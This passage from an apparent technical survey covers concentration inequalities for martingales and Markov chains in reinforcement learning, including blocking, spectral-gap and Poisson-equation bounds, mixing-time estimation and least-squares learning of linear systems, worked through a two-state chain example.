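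*Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning* goes further by applying Freedman's inequality to differences between value estimates. If such a difference always lies between 0 and $H$, its variance is at most $H$ times its mean, so a small mean implies a small variance. The Azuma–Hoeffding bound would still scale with the full range $H$, even in a deterministic environment. A learner could avoid dependence between $\hat V$ and the data used to test it by fitting $\hat V$ on a separate batch, but each estimate would then use only part of the sample.

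### Sharper and scale-free bounds

For a vector martingale whose $k$th step has length at most $a_k$, an older result by Pinelis gives the Azuma-type bound $2\exp(-x^2/2\sigma^2)$ on the probability that its length reaches $x$, where $\sigma^2=\sum_ka_k^2$, regardless of dimension. *Concentration inequalities for vector-valued martingales* (Juškevičius and Šileikis, 2026) replaces this bound with $2e^3/9\approx4.46$ times the probability that a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ has absolute value at least $x$. At three standard deviations, the bound drops from 0.022 to 0.012. The new result improves the constants, but like Azuma–Hoeffding it uses only the sizes of the steps, so it would not fix the estimate of a rare switch.

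Janz's bound helps more when the variance is small, and it too extends to vectors. In the switch example with the same $\rho$, it gives a margin of 0.0055, while a well-known earlier inequality of this type, by Faury and colleagues in 2020, would give 0.0093. Janz's bound also drops the requirement that each step be a noise term times a predictable vector. This matters for estimating a whole distribution over next states, because the error from one visit is then the indicator vector of the observed state minus the vector of true probabilities, which can point in many directions. Janz's theorem covers this case even with infinitely many possible next states.

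The regulariser $A_0$ raises a more basic question. If one measures all features in different units, the self-normalised ratio without $A_0$ stays the same, but the 2011 bound changes. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression*, ask whether a bound can do without $A_0$ altogether. With one feature it can. If the noise is a fair coin toss between $+1$ and $-1$, then

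$$\mathbb{E}\bigg[\frac{\big(\sum_{k\le T}\eta_k\phi_k\big)^2}{\sum_{k\le T}\phi_k^2}\bigg]\le4\log T+2,$$

however large or small the features are and however the learner picks them. Some choices of features force the ratio up to $\log T$, so the logarithm has to stay.

With two or more features, the answer is no. The expected value of the corresponding ratio can be arbitrarily close to $T$, its maximum. The construction picks each new feature vector orthogonal to the current noise sum, on the self-normalised scale, and much larger than the previous ones, so each step adds nearly 1 to the ratio. The 2011 theorem still holds for this sequence because the determinant of $A_t$ grows by a constant factor at every step, so its logarithm grows in proportion to $T$. Rescaling the whole sequence so that no feature vector is longer than 1 makes the early ones exponentially small, and any fixed $A_0$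 then dominates them.

Chen, Qian and colleagues recover a scale-free bound in higher dimensions by assuming that the features are partly random. Whatever the past data, the probability that the next feature vector falls in any given region must be at most $C$ times that region's probability under some fixed distribution. The squared ratio is then at most of order $\sqrt{dCT\log(T/\delta)}$ for noise of unit size. This is far larger than the $d\log T$ of the regularised bound, so a learner that knows roughly how large its features are should keep the regulariser. In tabular problems, the scale is known because every feature is 0 or 1.

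## Where the mixing time enters Markov-chain bounds

The second question about the two-state chain was what share of its time it spends in state 1. The error in the observed share comes entirely from visitation fluctuation, so the bounds for martingale differences don't apply to it directly.

### What slow switching costs

Suppose a fair coin picks the starting state and the learner watches for $T=10{,}000$ steps. Each indicator $\mathbf 1\{s_t=1\}$ has variance 1/4. Two indicators $k$ steps apart have covariance $\tfrac14\times0.98^k$, because the influence of the earlier state shrinks by a factor of 0.98 at each step. Adding up the covariances of all pairs gives

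$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf 1\{s_t=1\}\Big)\approx\frac{1}{4T}\Big(1+2\sum_{k\ge1}0.98^k\Big)=\frac{1}{4T}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $p=0.01$ the last factor is 99, so the standard error is about 0.050, compared with 0.005 for independent draws. The 10,000 observations give the same standard error as about 101 independent draws, and this number is their effective sample size.

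Equivalently, the chain keeps its state with probability 0.98 at each step and otherwise tosses a fair coin to pick a new one. Half of these tosses leave the state unchanged, so the chain still switches with probability 0.01. In 10,000 steps there are about 200 tosses. Some results last for a few steps and others for hundreds, so they have unequal weight in an average over the steps. This reduces the effective number of independent samples from 200 to about 101.

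The extra error is in the estimate itself, so no choice of inequality removes it. About a third of learners observing such a chain would see a share below 0.45 or above 0.55. The normal approximation gives a 95% margin of 0.097, and a valid bound can't be much smaller.

Computing the share from the two estimated switch probabilities doesn't reduce the error either, since their standard errors of 0.0014 produce an error of about 0.050 in the share. To do better, the learner needs outside knowledge. For example, if it knew that the two switch probabilities were equal, it would know the share without any data.

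The mixing time alone does not determine how dependence affects the standard error. A chain with $p=0.99$, which switches at almost every step, also has a mixing time of 35, but its $(1-p)/p$ is $1/99$. The standard error of the share is therefore 0.0005, a tenth of its value for independent draws. A bound that uses only the mixing time must hold for both chains.

### Blocking

The most direct proof cuts the trajectory into nearly independent pieces. Bernstein used the idea in 1927, and Yu's 1994 paper is the standard reference for it. In *An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications*, Mirzaei, Maurer and colleagues (2025) divide $n=2m\tau$ observations into $2m$ consecutive blocks of length $\tau$, and put the odd-numbered blocks in one set and the even-numbered ones in another. Within each set, a gap of $\tau$ steps separates every block from the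 next.

The $\beta$-mixing coefficient $\beta(\tau)$ measures what the gap leaves behind. It is the largest error one can make in the probability of any event by treating the past and the future beyond a gap of $\tau$ steps as independent. For a stationary Markov chain it equals the average distance from stationarity after $\tau$ steps, which is $0.5\times0.98^\tau$ here. Treating all $m$ blocks of a set as independent costs at most $(m-1)\beta(\tau)$ in probability. If $A$ and $A'$ are the averages over the two sets, then

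$$\Pr(\text{error}>\varepsilon)\le\Pr{}_{\!\text{ind}}\big(A\text{ errs by}>\varepsilon\big)+\Pr{}_{\!\text{ind}}\big(A'\text{ errs by}>\varepsilon\big)+2(m-1)\beta(\tau),$$

where the subscript means that the blocks in a set are independent. Any inequality for independent data can then handle the first two terms.

The gap has to be much longer than the mixing time. In the example, blocks of 35 steps give a penalty of about 70, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Blocks of 500 steps reduce the penalty to 0.0004 but leave only ten blocks in each set, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 0.47. The best compromise is blocks of about 333 steps, which leave 15 blocks per set and give a margin of 0.40, about four times the true spread.

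Hoeffding's inequality allows each block average to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, although averages over 500 steps have a standard deviation of only 0.21. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore use a Bernstein-type inequality. If each observation is within $c$ of a fixed centre and $V_\tau$ is the average variance of the block averages, their margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\tau V_\tau}{n}\Big(1+2\log\frac{2}{\delta'}\Big)}+\frac{8\tau c}{3n}\log\frac{2}{\delta'},\qquad\delta'=\delta-2(m-1)\beta(\tau).$$

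In the chain, $\tau V_\tau$ approaches 24.75 as the blocks grow, so a cautious choice of $\tau$ adds little to the first part and mainly enlarges the second, which shrinks like $1/n$. After 10,000 steps the second part is still large, and the margin improves only from 0.40 to 0.38. After 100,000 steps, with blocks of 500, the margin is 0.087, compared with 0.15 for Hoeffding.

They also show how to estimate $V_\tau$ from the same trajectory, though the resulting bound has larger constants. For 10,000 steps and 500-step blocks, the second term of that bound alone would be 2.4, so the bound needs a much longer run. $\beta(\tau)$ still has to come from another source, and Mirzaei and colleagues concede that people who study an unknown process mostly choose a value that seems plausible.

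### Revealing the trajectory one state at a time

One can also turn the error into a martingale. Take any function $\varphi$ of the whole trajectory and define

$$D_i=\mathbb E[\varphi\mid\mathcal F_i]-\mathbb E[\varphi\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}],$$

the change in the forecast of $\varphi$ when observation $i$ arrives. These terms are martingale differences and add up to $\varphi-\mathbb E[\varphi]$, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies once their sizes are known. For independent data, each new observation affects only its own contribution to $\varphi$. For dependent data, it also changes the forecast of everything that follows.

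Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration inequalities for dependent random variables via the martingale method*, bound this effect. If altering one observation changes $\varphi$ by at most $c$, then

$$|D_i|\le c\Big(1+\sum_{j>i}\bar\eta_{ij}\Big),$$

where the mixing coefficient $\bar\eta_{ij}$ is the greatest total variation distance that a change in observation $i$ can make to the distribution of everything from time $j$ onwards. For a Markov chain, suppose the next-state distributions from any two states are at most $\theta<1$ apart. The bracket is then at most $1/(1-\theta)$.

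In the example $\theta=0.98$, so the bracket is at most 50. For an average of $n$ observations, $c=1/n$ and the theorem becomes

$$\Pr\big(|\text{average}-\text{its mean}|\ge x\big)\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{n x^2}{2\times50^2}\Big).$$

After 10,000 steps the 95% margin is 1.36, which is wider than the share's whole range of 0 to 1. The bound on the increments is tight, since a switch changes the expected future time in state 1 by about 50 steps. The margin is so wide because Azuma–Hoeffding allows for a change of that size at every step, but only one step in a hundred is a switch. It therefore uses $50^2=2{,}500$ per step when the true variance per step is about 25.

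*Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* (Paulin, 2012; journal version 2015) reduces the square of the mixing time in the bound to its first power by revealing the trajectory in blocks. The proof uses a construction by Katalin Marton in which two copies of the chain agree before block $i$, differ in that block, and are coupled to coincide again as soon as possible. The entries of a matrix $\Gamma$ bound the probability that the copies still differ in each later block.

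Let $\tau(\varepsilon)$ be the number of steps after which the distributions from any two starting states are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. With blocks of that length, the entries of $\Gamma$ to the right of the diagonal are at most $1,\varepsilon,\varepsilon^2,\dots$, and the matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of at most $(2-\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$. For an average of $n$ observations in $[0,1]$, this gives

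$$\Pr\big(|\text{average}-\text{its mean}|\ge x\big)\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{2nx^2}{\tau_{\min}}\Big),\qquad\tau_{\min}=\inf_{0\le\varepsilon<1}\tau(\varepsilon)\Big(\frac{2-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\Big)^2.$$

Here $\tau(\varepsilon)$ is based on the distance between the chain's distributions from two starting states, whereas the usual mixing time $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is based on the distance from one starting state's distribution to the stationary distribution. In the two-state chain, the pairwise distance after $t$ steps is $0.98^t$, twice the distance to stationarity. The best block length is 30 steps, which gives $\varepsilon\approx0.545$ and $\tau_{\min}\approx30\times10.24\approx307$. The 95% margin is 0.24, about two and a half times the true spread. Paulin's simpler bound $\tau_{\min}\le9\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ gives 315 and almost the same margin.

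Confusing the two definitions would make the margin too small. After one step the chain is within 0.49 of stationarity. Putting $\varepsilon=0.49$ and one step into the formula would give 8.8 instead of 307, and a "95% margin" of 0.040, which is smaller than one standard error.

The bound is looser than the best bounds for averages, but it covers any function that no single observation can change by much. One example is the total variation distance between the observed state frequencies and the stationary distribution.

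### The spectral gap

Sharper bounds for averages use the amount by which one step of the chain reduces the variation of a function of the state. Let $P$ be the transition matrix. Applying $P$ to a function replaces its value at each state with its expected value at the next state. Let $\lambda$ be the largest factor by which this can multiply the function's standard deviation under the stationary distribution. The absolute spectral gap is $1-\lambda$. A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from $s$ to $s'$ as often as from $s'$ to $s$ for every pair of states. For a reversible chain, $\lambda$ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue other than the first. Every two-state chain with a positive chance of leaving each state is reversible, and in the example $\lambda=0.98$.

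For a stationary chain and a function $f$ with values in $[0,1]$,

$$\Pr\Big(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n f(s_t)-\mu(f)\ge x\Big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,2nx^2\Big).$$

León and Perron proved the reversible case in 2004, and Fan, Jiang and Sun published the general statement in 2021. *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (Kachaiev, 2026) gives a shorter proof that starts from the same exponential as Azuma–Hoeffding. By the Markov property, $\mathbb E\,e^{\theta\sum f(s_t)}$ is a matrix product in which multiplication by $e^{\theta f}$ alternates with $P$.

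The main step compares $P$ with the chain that keeps its state with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise draws a fresh one from the stationary distribution. If $Q$ is the transition matrix of that chain, then $P=Q^{1/2}KQ^{1/2}$ for some $K$ that never increases the length of a vector. Dropping $K$ leaves one factor per time step, and each factor is at most

$$\exp\Big(\theta\mu(f)+\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{\theta^2}{8}\Big).$$

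Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the bound that Hoeffding used for independent terms. Markov's inequality then completes the proof, as before.

The keep-or-redraw chain in this proof is the two-state example, so the factor $(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)=1/99$ matches the variance calculation. Kachaiev points to such a two-state chain to show that no larger factor is possible. After 10,000 steps, the bound gives a 95% margin of 0.135, compared with 0.097 from the normal approximation. This is the usual gap between Hoeffding's inequality and the normal distribution.

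The theorem assumes a stationary start. If the starting distribution instead gives no state more than $M$ times its stationary probability, the bound still holds with its right-hand side multiplied by $M$. If the example starts in state 0, $M=2$ and the margin rises to 0.147. Starting in a state with stationary probability one in a million would add 13.8 to the logarithm.

The absolute gap is the same for $p=0.99$ and $p=0.01$, because the second eigenvalues, $-0.98$ and $0.98$, have the same absolute value. For a single fixed function on a reversible chain, the bound can use the signed eigenvalue instead, with negative values replaced by zero. For $p=0.99$, this gives the ordinary Hoeffding bound.

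Paulin uses the alternating chain ($p=1$) to show why this fails when the function changes over time. If $f$ is $+1$ in one state and $-1$ in the other, its sum over $n$ steps stays between $-1$ and $1$. If the sign of $f$ also flips at every step, the sum is $n$ or $-n$.

Chains in reinforcement learning are seldom reversible, since a useful policy tends to go somewhere. In such a chain, a single step may fail to flatten some functions even though several steps together do. Paulin's pseudo-spectral gap looks further ahead:

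$$\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}=\max_{k\ge1}\frac1k\,\mathrm{gap}\big((P^*)^kP^k\big),$$

where $P^*$ is the transition matrix of the chain run backwards and $\mathrm{gap}$ is one minus the second-largest eigenvalue. It is at least $1/(2t_{\mathrm{mix}})$. The variance of a sum of $n$ terms, each with stationary variance $V$, is at most $4nV/\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$, or $2nV/\gamma$ for a reversible chain whose second-largest eigenvalue is $1-\gamma$. In the example the reversible bound is 25 per step, almost exactly the true 24.75.

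Fan, Jiang and Sun found that Paulin's proof of his Bernstein-type inequalities on general state spaces was incomplete, and Paulin later corrected it. *Non-asymptotic Estimates for Markov Transition Matrices via Spectral Gap Methods* (2024) reports an apparent gap in a key lemma in two papers by Fan, Jiang and Sun, including their 2021 paper. Kachaiev's proof takes a different route.

### The Poisson equation

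The spectral proof never produces a martingale. The Poisson equation does, and it shows exactly where the mixing time goes. For a function $f$ of the state, it asks for a function $u$ with

$$u(s)-\mathbb E[u(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s]=f(s)-\mu(f)\qquad\text{for every state }s.$$

When the chain mixes, one solution is the total expected excess of $f$ over its long-run mean, from now on, for a chain that starts in $s$. Replacing $f(s_t)-\mu(f)$ by the left-hand side and regrouping gives

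$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[f(s_t)-\mu(f)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[u(s_{t+1})-\mathbb E[u(s_{t+1})\mid s_t]\Big]+u(s_0)-u(s_T).$$

The sum on the right consists of martingale differences. The remainder involves only the first and last states.

For the share question $f(s)=\mathbf 1\{s=1\}$, and by symmetry we can try $u(1)=b$ and $u(0)=-b$. In state 1 the equation reads $b-0.98\,b=0.5$, so $b=25$. The expected next value of $u$ is 24.5 from state 1 and −24.5 from state 0. The increments are therefore:

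| Step | Probability | Martingale increment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 1 → 0 | 0.01 | −49.5 |
| 0 → 0 | 0.99 | −0.5 |
| 0 → 1 | 0.01 | 49.5 |

The original terms were never larger than 0.5, and the new ones reach almost a hundred times that size. Slow mixing has become large, rare increments. Their conditional variance is $0.99\times0.25+0.01\times49.5^2=24.75$ in either state, which is 99/4 again. (For general $p$, $b=1/(4p)$ and the variance is $(1-p)/(4p)$.)

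Azuma–Hoeffding with every increment bounded by 49.5 gives a margin of 1.34, which is useless for the same reason as the earlier 1.36. Freedman's inequality uses the variance and gives 0.141. The remainder is at most 50 and adds at most 0.005 to the average, so the final margin is 0.146 from any starting state.

| Bound for the share after 10,000 steps | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Kontorovich and Ramanan | 1.36 |
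| Blocking with Hoeffding | 0.40 |
| Paulin's bound for general functions | 0.24 |
| Poisson equation with Freedman | 0.146 |
| Spectral Hoeffding, stationary start | 0.135 |
| Normal approximation | 0.097 |

The good result for the Poisson equation depends on knowing $u$, which here required knowing the chain. When the chain is unknown, one needs a general bound on the size of $u$. Lee and Orabona (2026), in *A Single Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)*, prove that the equation has a solution whose size is at most $16\,\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}$ times the largest absolute value of $f$, where $\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is a constant such that the distance to stationarity after $k$ steps is at most $4\times2^{-k/\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}}$. For the two-state chain this bound is about 550, while the true size of $u$ is 25.

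The method can also handle learning algorithms, whose estimates change as data arrive. Let $f_t$ be the function at step $t$, determined by the data before that step. At each step, one can hold $f_t$ fixed and solve for the corresponding $u_t$. There is still a martingale part, and the remainder gains terms of the form $u_t(s_{t+1})-u_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$, which are small if the estimates change slowly. Lee and Orabona use this method for temporal-difference learning, and the factor $\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}$ also appears in their error bound.

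### What the bounds assume

Most of these results concern a single Markov chain, which in reinforcement learning means a fixed policy. The theorem of Kontorovich and Ramanan and Paulin's general bound also allow transition probabilities that vary over time, so they cover a policy that changes on a schedule set in advance. A policy that reacts to the data is harder to handle because one unusual observation may alter every later action, and the coefficients $\bar\eta_{ij}$ must account for that too.

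Ortner (2019), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration*, avoids the problem by assembling a separate path for each candidate policy from stored transitions, using each transition at most once per path. Paulin's bound then applies to one fixed policy at a time. The error in a policy's average reward splits into noise in the rewards, which Ortner bounds with Azuma–Hoeffding, and error in the state frequencies, which needs the mixing time. With $n$ steps on the path, the bounds are

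$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(8tT/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{9\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}\log(8tT/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $t$ is the current time step and $T$ the planned length of the run. For a mixing time of 35, the second is almost 18 times the first.

The influence of the chain's starting state must also fade. If a chain has two separate parts with no way between them, the share of time it spends in a state always depends on where it began, and the bounds do not apply. A periodic chain is a milder case. The alternating chain never mixes, so blocking and both bounds that reveal the trajectory step by step give no guarantee. But the Poisson equation still has a solution, with $u=\pm0.25$. Its martingale increments are all zero, so the whole error is a remainder of at most $0.5/T$. *Non-asymptotic Estimates* likewise gives error bounds for estimated transition probabilities in any finite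 chain that can get from every state to every other, periodic or not.

A non-stationary start usually has little effect. Blocking and the bounds of Kontorovich and Ramanan and of Paulin are centred on the expected average for the actual start. For the two-state chain started in state 0, that average differs from one half by 0.0025 after 10,000 steps. In the spectral bound, the start affects only the factor $M$ in front. *Concentration from Product Moments via an Additional Element of Randomness* (2026) gives a bound that needs only the mixing time, and the start again affects only a factor in front. The effective number of steps in that bound is the length of the run divided by the time the chain takes to come within 1/8 of stationarity. That time is 69 steps in the example.

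Bounds that measure dependence only by the mixing time or the spectral gap remain valid when a chain mixes slowly, but they can be needlessly wide because they don't account for how quickly the function being averaged decorrelates. Suppose each step of the two-state chain also comes with an independent fair coin toss, and the learner wants the long-run frequency of heads. The combined chain still has a mixing time of 35, so Paulin's general bound still gives a margin of 0.24. Because the tosses are independent, the Poisson solution for heads is $\pm\tfrac12$, and Freedman's inequality gives a margin of 0.014. Blocking with a variance term also gives a tighter bound.

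Finally, these bounds require a value for the mixing time or the gap. The spectral bound needs only an upper limit on $\lambda$, and a cautious limit doesn't widen the margin too much. Assuming 0.99 instead of 0.98 raises it from 0.135 to 0.19. Guessing the mixing time is riskier because the guess may be too small. Ortner considers guessing $\log T$ for a run of length $T$, which is certain to be large enough eventually, but for a mixing time of 35 this takes about $1.6\times10^{15}$ steps.

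### Estimating the mixing time from one trajectory

In the two-state chain, a learner can estimate the mixing time quite well from its own data. The gap is the sum of the two switch probabilities, and 10,000 steps contain about 100 switches, enough to estimate the gap to within about 10%.

Estimating the mixing time from data is circular in general, because the accuracy of the estimate depends on how fast the chain mixes. In *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015) gave the first confidence interval for the mixing time that needs no prior knowledge of the chain beyond reversibility. They avoid the circularity by first estimating the transition probabilities, with errors that depend only on the number of visits to each state. They then use these estimates to compute the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, where small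 errors in the entries cause only small errors in the eigenvalues.

The gap then determines the mixing time up to a logarithm. If $\gamma_\star$ is the absolute spectral gap and $\mu_{\min}$ the smallest stationary probability, then

$$\Big(\frac1{\gamma_\star}-1\Big)\log2\;\le\;t_{\mathrm{mix}}\;\le\;\frac1{\gamma_\star}\log\frac{4}{\mu_{\min}}.$$

For the two-state chain this puts the mixing time between 34 and 104.

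Their first analysis required a run of order $1/(\mu_{\min}\gamma_\star^3)$, ignoring logarithms, to estimate the gap to within a constant factor. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017), a later version written with Levin and Peres, reduced this to $1/(\mu_{\min}\gamma_\star)$. In the example, the required length falls from 250,000 to 100, before constants and logarithms.

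The improvement comes from looking at only every $a$th state. A gap of 0.02 is hard to distinguish from zero, but the chain observed every 32 steps has a gap of $1-0.98^{32}\approx0.48$, and a small error in estimating that larger gap causes only a small relative error in the original one. The procedure doubles $a$ until the estimated gap exceeds 0.31.

Rare states limit how accurately any method can estimate the spectral gap from a short run. Even among two-state chains with a gap of at least 1/2, Hsu and colleagues show that any estimator using a run shorter than about $1/(4\mu_{\min})$ can be off by 1/8 or more with probability at least 3/8. A learner that hasn't seen the rare state can't know how long the chain stays there. For $d$ states of roughly equal frequency, the run must be at least of order $d\log d/\gamma_\star$, although the chain mixes in about $\log d/\gamma_\star$ steps.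 *Quasi-optimal quantum Markov chain spectral gap estimation* (2026) concludes that, for large chains that mix fast, estimating the mixing time can take exponentially longer than mixing.

Without reversibility, small errors in the estimated transition matrix can cause large errors in its eigenvalues. Hsu and colleagues calculated that directly extending the method for reversible chains would give an interval whose width shrinks like $n^{-1/(2d)}$ for $d$ states. With ten states, halving the width would take about a million times as much data. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* avoids this by estimating the pseudo-spectral gap, which is computed from symmetric matrices. Wolfer (2019), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Ergodic Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory*, estimates a contraction coefficient instead of eigenvalues. This coefficient is related to the $\theta$ above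 and determines the mixing time up to small constants.

Another response is to instead estimate the average mixing time, which weights each starting state by its stationary probability. Suppose an otherwise fast chain falls into a trap once in a billion steps and takes a thousand steps on average to get out. The trap raises the mixing time to about 1,400, but it barely affects the average mixing time because the chain spends only a millionth of its time there. *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024) shows how to estimate this quantity from one trajectory through the $\beta$-mixing coefficients.

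This target turns out to be hard as well. Judd and Esposito (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, compare the problem with an upper bound by Wolfer and Alquier. To locate the time at which $\beta$ falls to a threshold $\xi$, with relative tolerance $\epsilon$ on the threshold, a run of order

$$\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{(\xi\epsilon)^2}\,\max\Big\{J,\;\log\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\delta}\Big\}$$

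is enough, up to logarithmic factors. Here $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is the ordinary worst-case mixing time, and $J$ is an effective number of state pairs that can be as large as the square of the number of states. Judd and Esposito prove that some chains do require $t_{\mathrm{mix}}/(\xi\epsilon)^2$. They also show that the factor $J$ is necessary up to a logarithm, though only for $\xi=1/20$ and tolerances below about one in a million.

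These lower bounds describe rates. The explicit constant in the first is less than $10^{-16}$, too small to rule out any run of practical length. The difficult chains have average and worst-case mixing times of similar size. For a chain with a rare trap, where the worst-case time is much larger than the average, it remains open whether a learner needs a run as long as the worst case suggests.

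## Regression along a trajectory

A learner that predicts the next state from the current one often doesn't need an estimate of the mixing time. As in estimating the switch probability of the two-state chain, the error may consist entirely of transition noise, and slow mixing can even make the problem easier. This holds only if the true regression function lies in the class the learner fits. Otherwise, the mixing time can reappear in the leading term of the error bound.

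### The noise term and the design term

The simplest case is a single number that follows

$$X_{t+1}=aX_t+\eta_t,$$

where the $\eta_t$ are independent normal draws with mean zero and variance 1. The learner observes one trajectory and estimates $a$ by least squares, which picks the value that minimises $\sum_t(X_{t+1}-aX_t)^2$. The error of this estimate is

$$\hat a-a=\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_tX_t}{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}X_t^2}.$$

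The numerator is the noise term. Each $X_t$ is known before $\eta_t$, so the weights $X_t$ are predictable and the products $\eta_tX_t$ are martingale differences for every value of $a$. The denominator is the design term, which measures how much the inputs varied.

When $|a|<1$, the variance of $X_t$ settles at $1/(1-a^2)$, so the design term is about $T/(1-a^2)$. The variance of the noise term equals the expected design term. The standard error of $\hat a$ is therefore about

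$$\sqrt{\frac{1-a^2}{T}}.$$

For $T=10{,}000$ this is 0.010 when $a=0$ and 0.0014 when $a=0.99$. In the second system the correlation between states takes 69 steps to halve, and yet its coefficient is seven times easier to estimate than that of a system with independent states. The same trajectories give very different results for the long-run average of $X_t$:

| $a$ | Typical size of $X_t$ | Standard error of $\hat a$ | Standard error of the average state |
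|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.0044 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 0.0014 | 1.0 |

When $a$ is close to 1, each shock stays in the state for a long time, so an average over the trajectory counts the same shock many times. At $a=0.99$ the effective sample size for the average is about 50. Persistent shocks help the regression, because they make the inputs larger while the noise in each prediction stays the same size. Using 50 instead of 10,000 in the formula for the standard error of $\hat a$ would give 0.020, which is fourteen times too large.

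"Easier" refers here to the absolute error in $a$. Forecasts many steps ahead depend on $1-a$, and when $a=0.99$, an error of 0.0014 is about 0.14% of $a$ but 14% of $1-a$. Slow mixing therefore still makes the system's long-run behaviour harder to learn.

### Why a lower bound on the design is enough

The design term depends on how often the trajectory visits large states, so it fluctuates with those visits. For $a=0.99$ and 10,000 steps, its standard deviation is about 14% of its mean, compared with 1.4% for $a=0$. In the share question, the fluctuation in visits was itself the error, but here it only affects the divisor of an error that is already small. If the design term is 14% below its mean, the standard error rises from 0.0014 to 0.0016.

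An unusually large design term $\sum_t X_t^2$ makes the estimate more accurate, so a proof only has to rule out unusually small values. This is much easier than showing that the sum is neither far above nor far below its mean. A few enormous values of $X_t^2$ can push the sum far above its mean, but since no term is negative, the sum can be very small only if nearly all the terms are small.

The random walk, $a=1$, has no stationary distribution and never mixes. In 90% of runs its design term lies between about $0.056\,T^2$ and $1.66\,T^2$. The upper end is 29 times the lower end, and this ratio doesn't shrink as the run gets longer, so any proof that relies on the design term settling near its mean fails. Even so, for $T=10{,}000$ the lower end is about 5.6 million, compared with 10,000 for independent inputs, and the typical error of $\hat a$ is a few ten-thousandths.

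With vector inputs and responses $Y_t=AX_t+\eta_t$, the split has the same form:

$$\hat A-A=\Big(\sum_t\eta_tX_t^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_tX_tX_t^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The design must now be large in every direction, which means that the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum_tX_tX_t^\top$ must be large.

It is important to measure the noise against the design that actually occurred, as self-normalised bounds do. Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, point out that an earlier analysis by Faradonbeh and colleagues bounded the two terms separately, and that its guarantee got worse as the system approached instability. They use a joint bound instead. Suppose the noise has variance at most $\sigma^2$, in the sub-Gaussian sense. The probability that the design term lies between $\beta_-$ and $\beta_+$ while the noise term exceeds $\alpha$ times its square root is then at most

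$$\log\Big(\frac{\beta_+}{\beta_-}\Big)\,e^{-\alpha^2/6\sigma^2}.$$

For the random walk, a 29-fold uncertainty about the design multiplies the failure probability by only about 3.4.

### Linear systems without mixing

The proof still needs a lower bound on the design term that doesn't rely on mixing. For this, Simchowitz and colleagues introduce the block martingale small-ball condition. A sequence $Z_1,Z_2,\dots$ satisfies it with block length $k$, size $\nu$ and probability $p$ if, for every $j$ and every possible history,

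$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\Pr\big(|Z_{j+i}|\ge\nu\mid\mathcal F_j\big)\ge p.$$

In other words, whatever has happened so far, the sequence can't be expected to spend almost all of the next $k$ steps close to zero. For vector inputs, the condition must hold in every direction, and $\nu$ may vary with the direction.

To see how this bounds the design term, cut the trajectory into $T/k$ blocks and call a block good if $|Z_t|\ge\nu$ for at least $pk/2$ of its steps. The expected number of such steps is at least $pk$ and their number can't exceed $k$, so each block is good with probability at least $p/2$ given the past. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then shows that at least a fraction $p/4$ of the blocks are good, except with probability $e^{-(T/k)p^2/8}$. Each good block adds at least $\nu^2pk/2$ to the sum of squares, and therefore

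$$\sum_{t=1}^TZ_t^2\ge\frac{p^2}{8}\,\nu^2\,T.$$

The blocks may depend on one another in any way, as long as each has a fair chance of being good given its past.

Linear systems $X_{t+1}=AX_t+\eta_t$ with normal noise satisfy the condition with $p=3/20$. Given the present, the state $t$ steps ahead is normal with covariance $\sigma^2\Gamma_t$, where

$$\Gamma_t=\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}A^s(A^s)^\top.$$

The matrix $\Gamma_t$, which control theorists call the controllability Gramian, describes how far the noise can push the state in $t$ steps. A normal variable with mean zero is at least one standard deviation from zero with probability above 3/10, and shifting its mean only raises that probability. In the second half of each block, the covariance is at least $\sigma^2\Gamma_{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}$, and counting only those steps halves the bound from 3/10 to 3/20.

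The main theorem covers every system whose spectral radius, the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of $A$, is at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest factor by which $\hat A-A$ can stretch a vector is at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{T\,\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma_k)}}\sqrt{d\log\frac d\delta+\log\det\big(\Gamma_T\Gamma_k^{-1}\big)},$$

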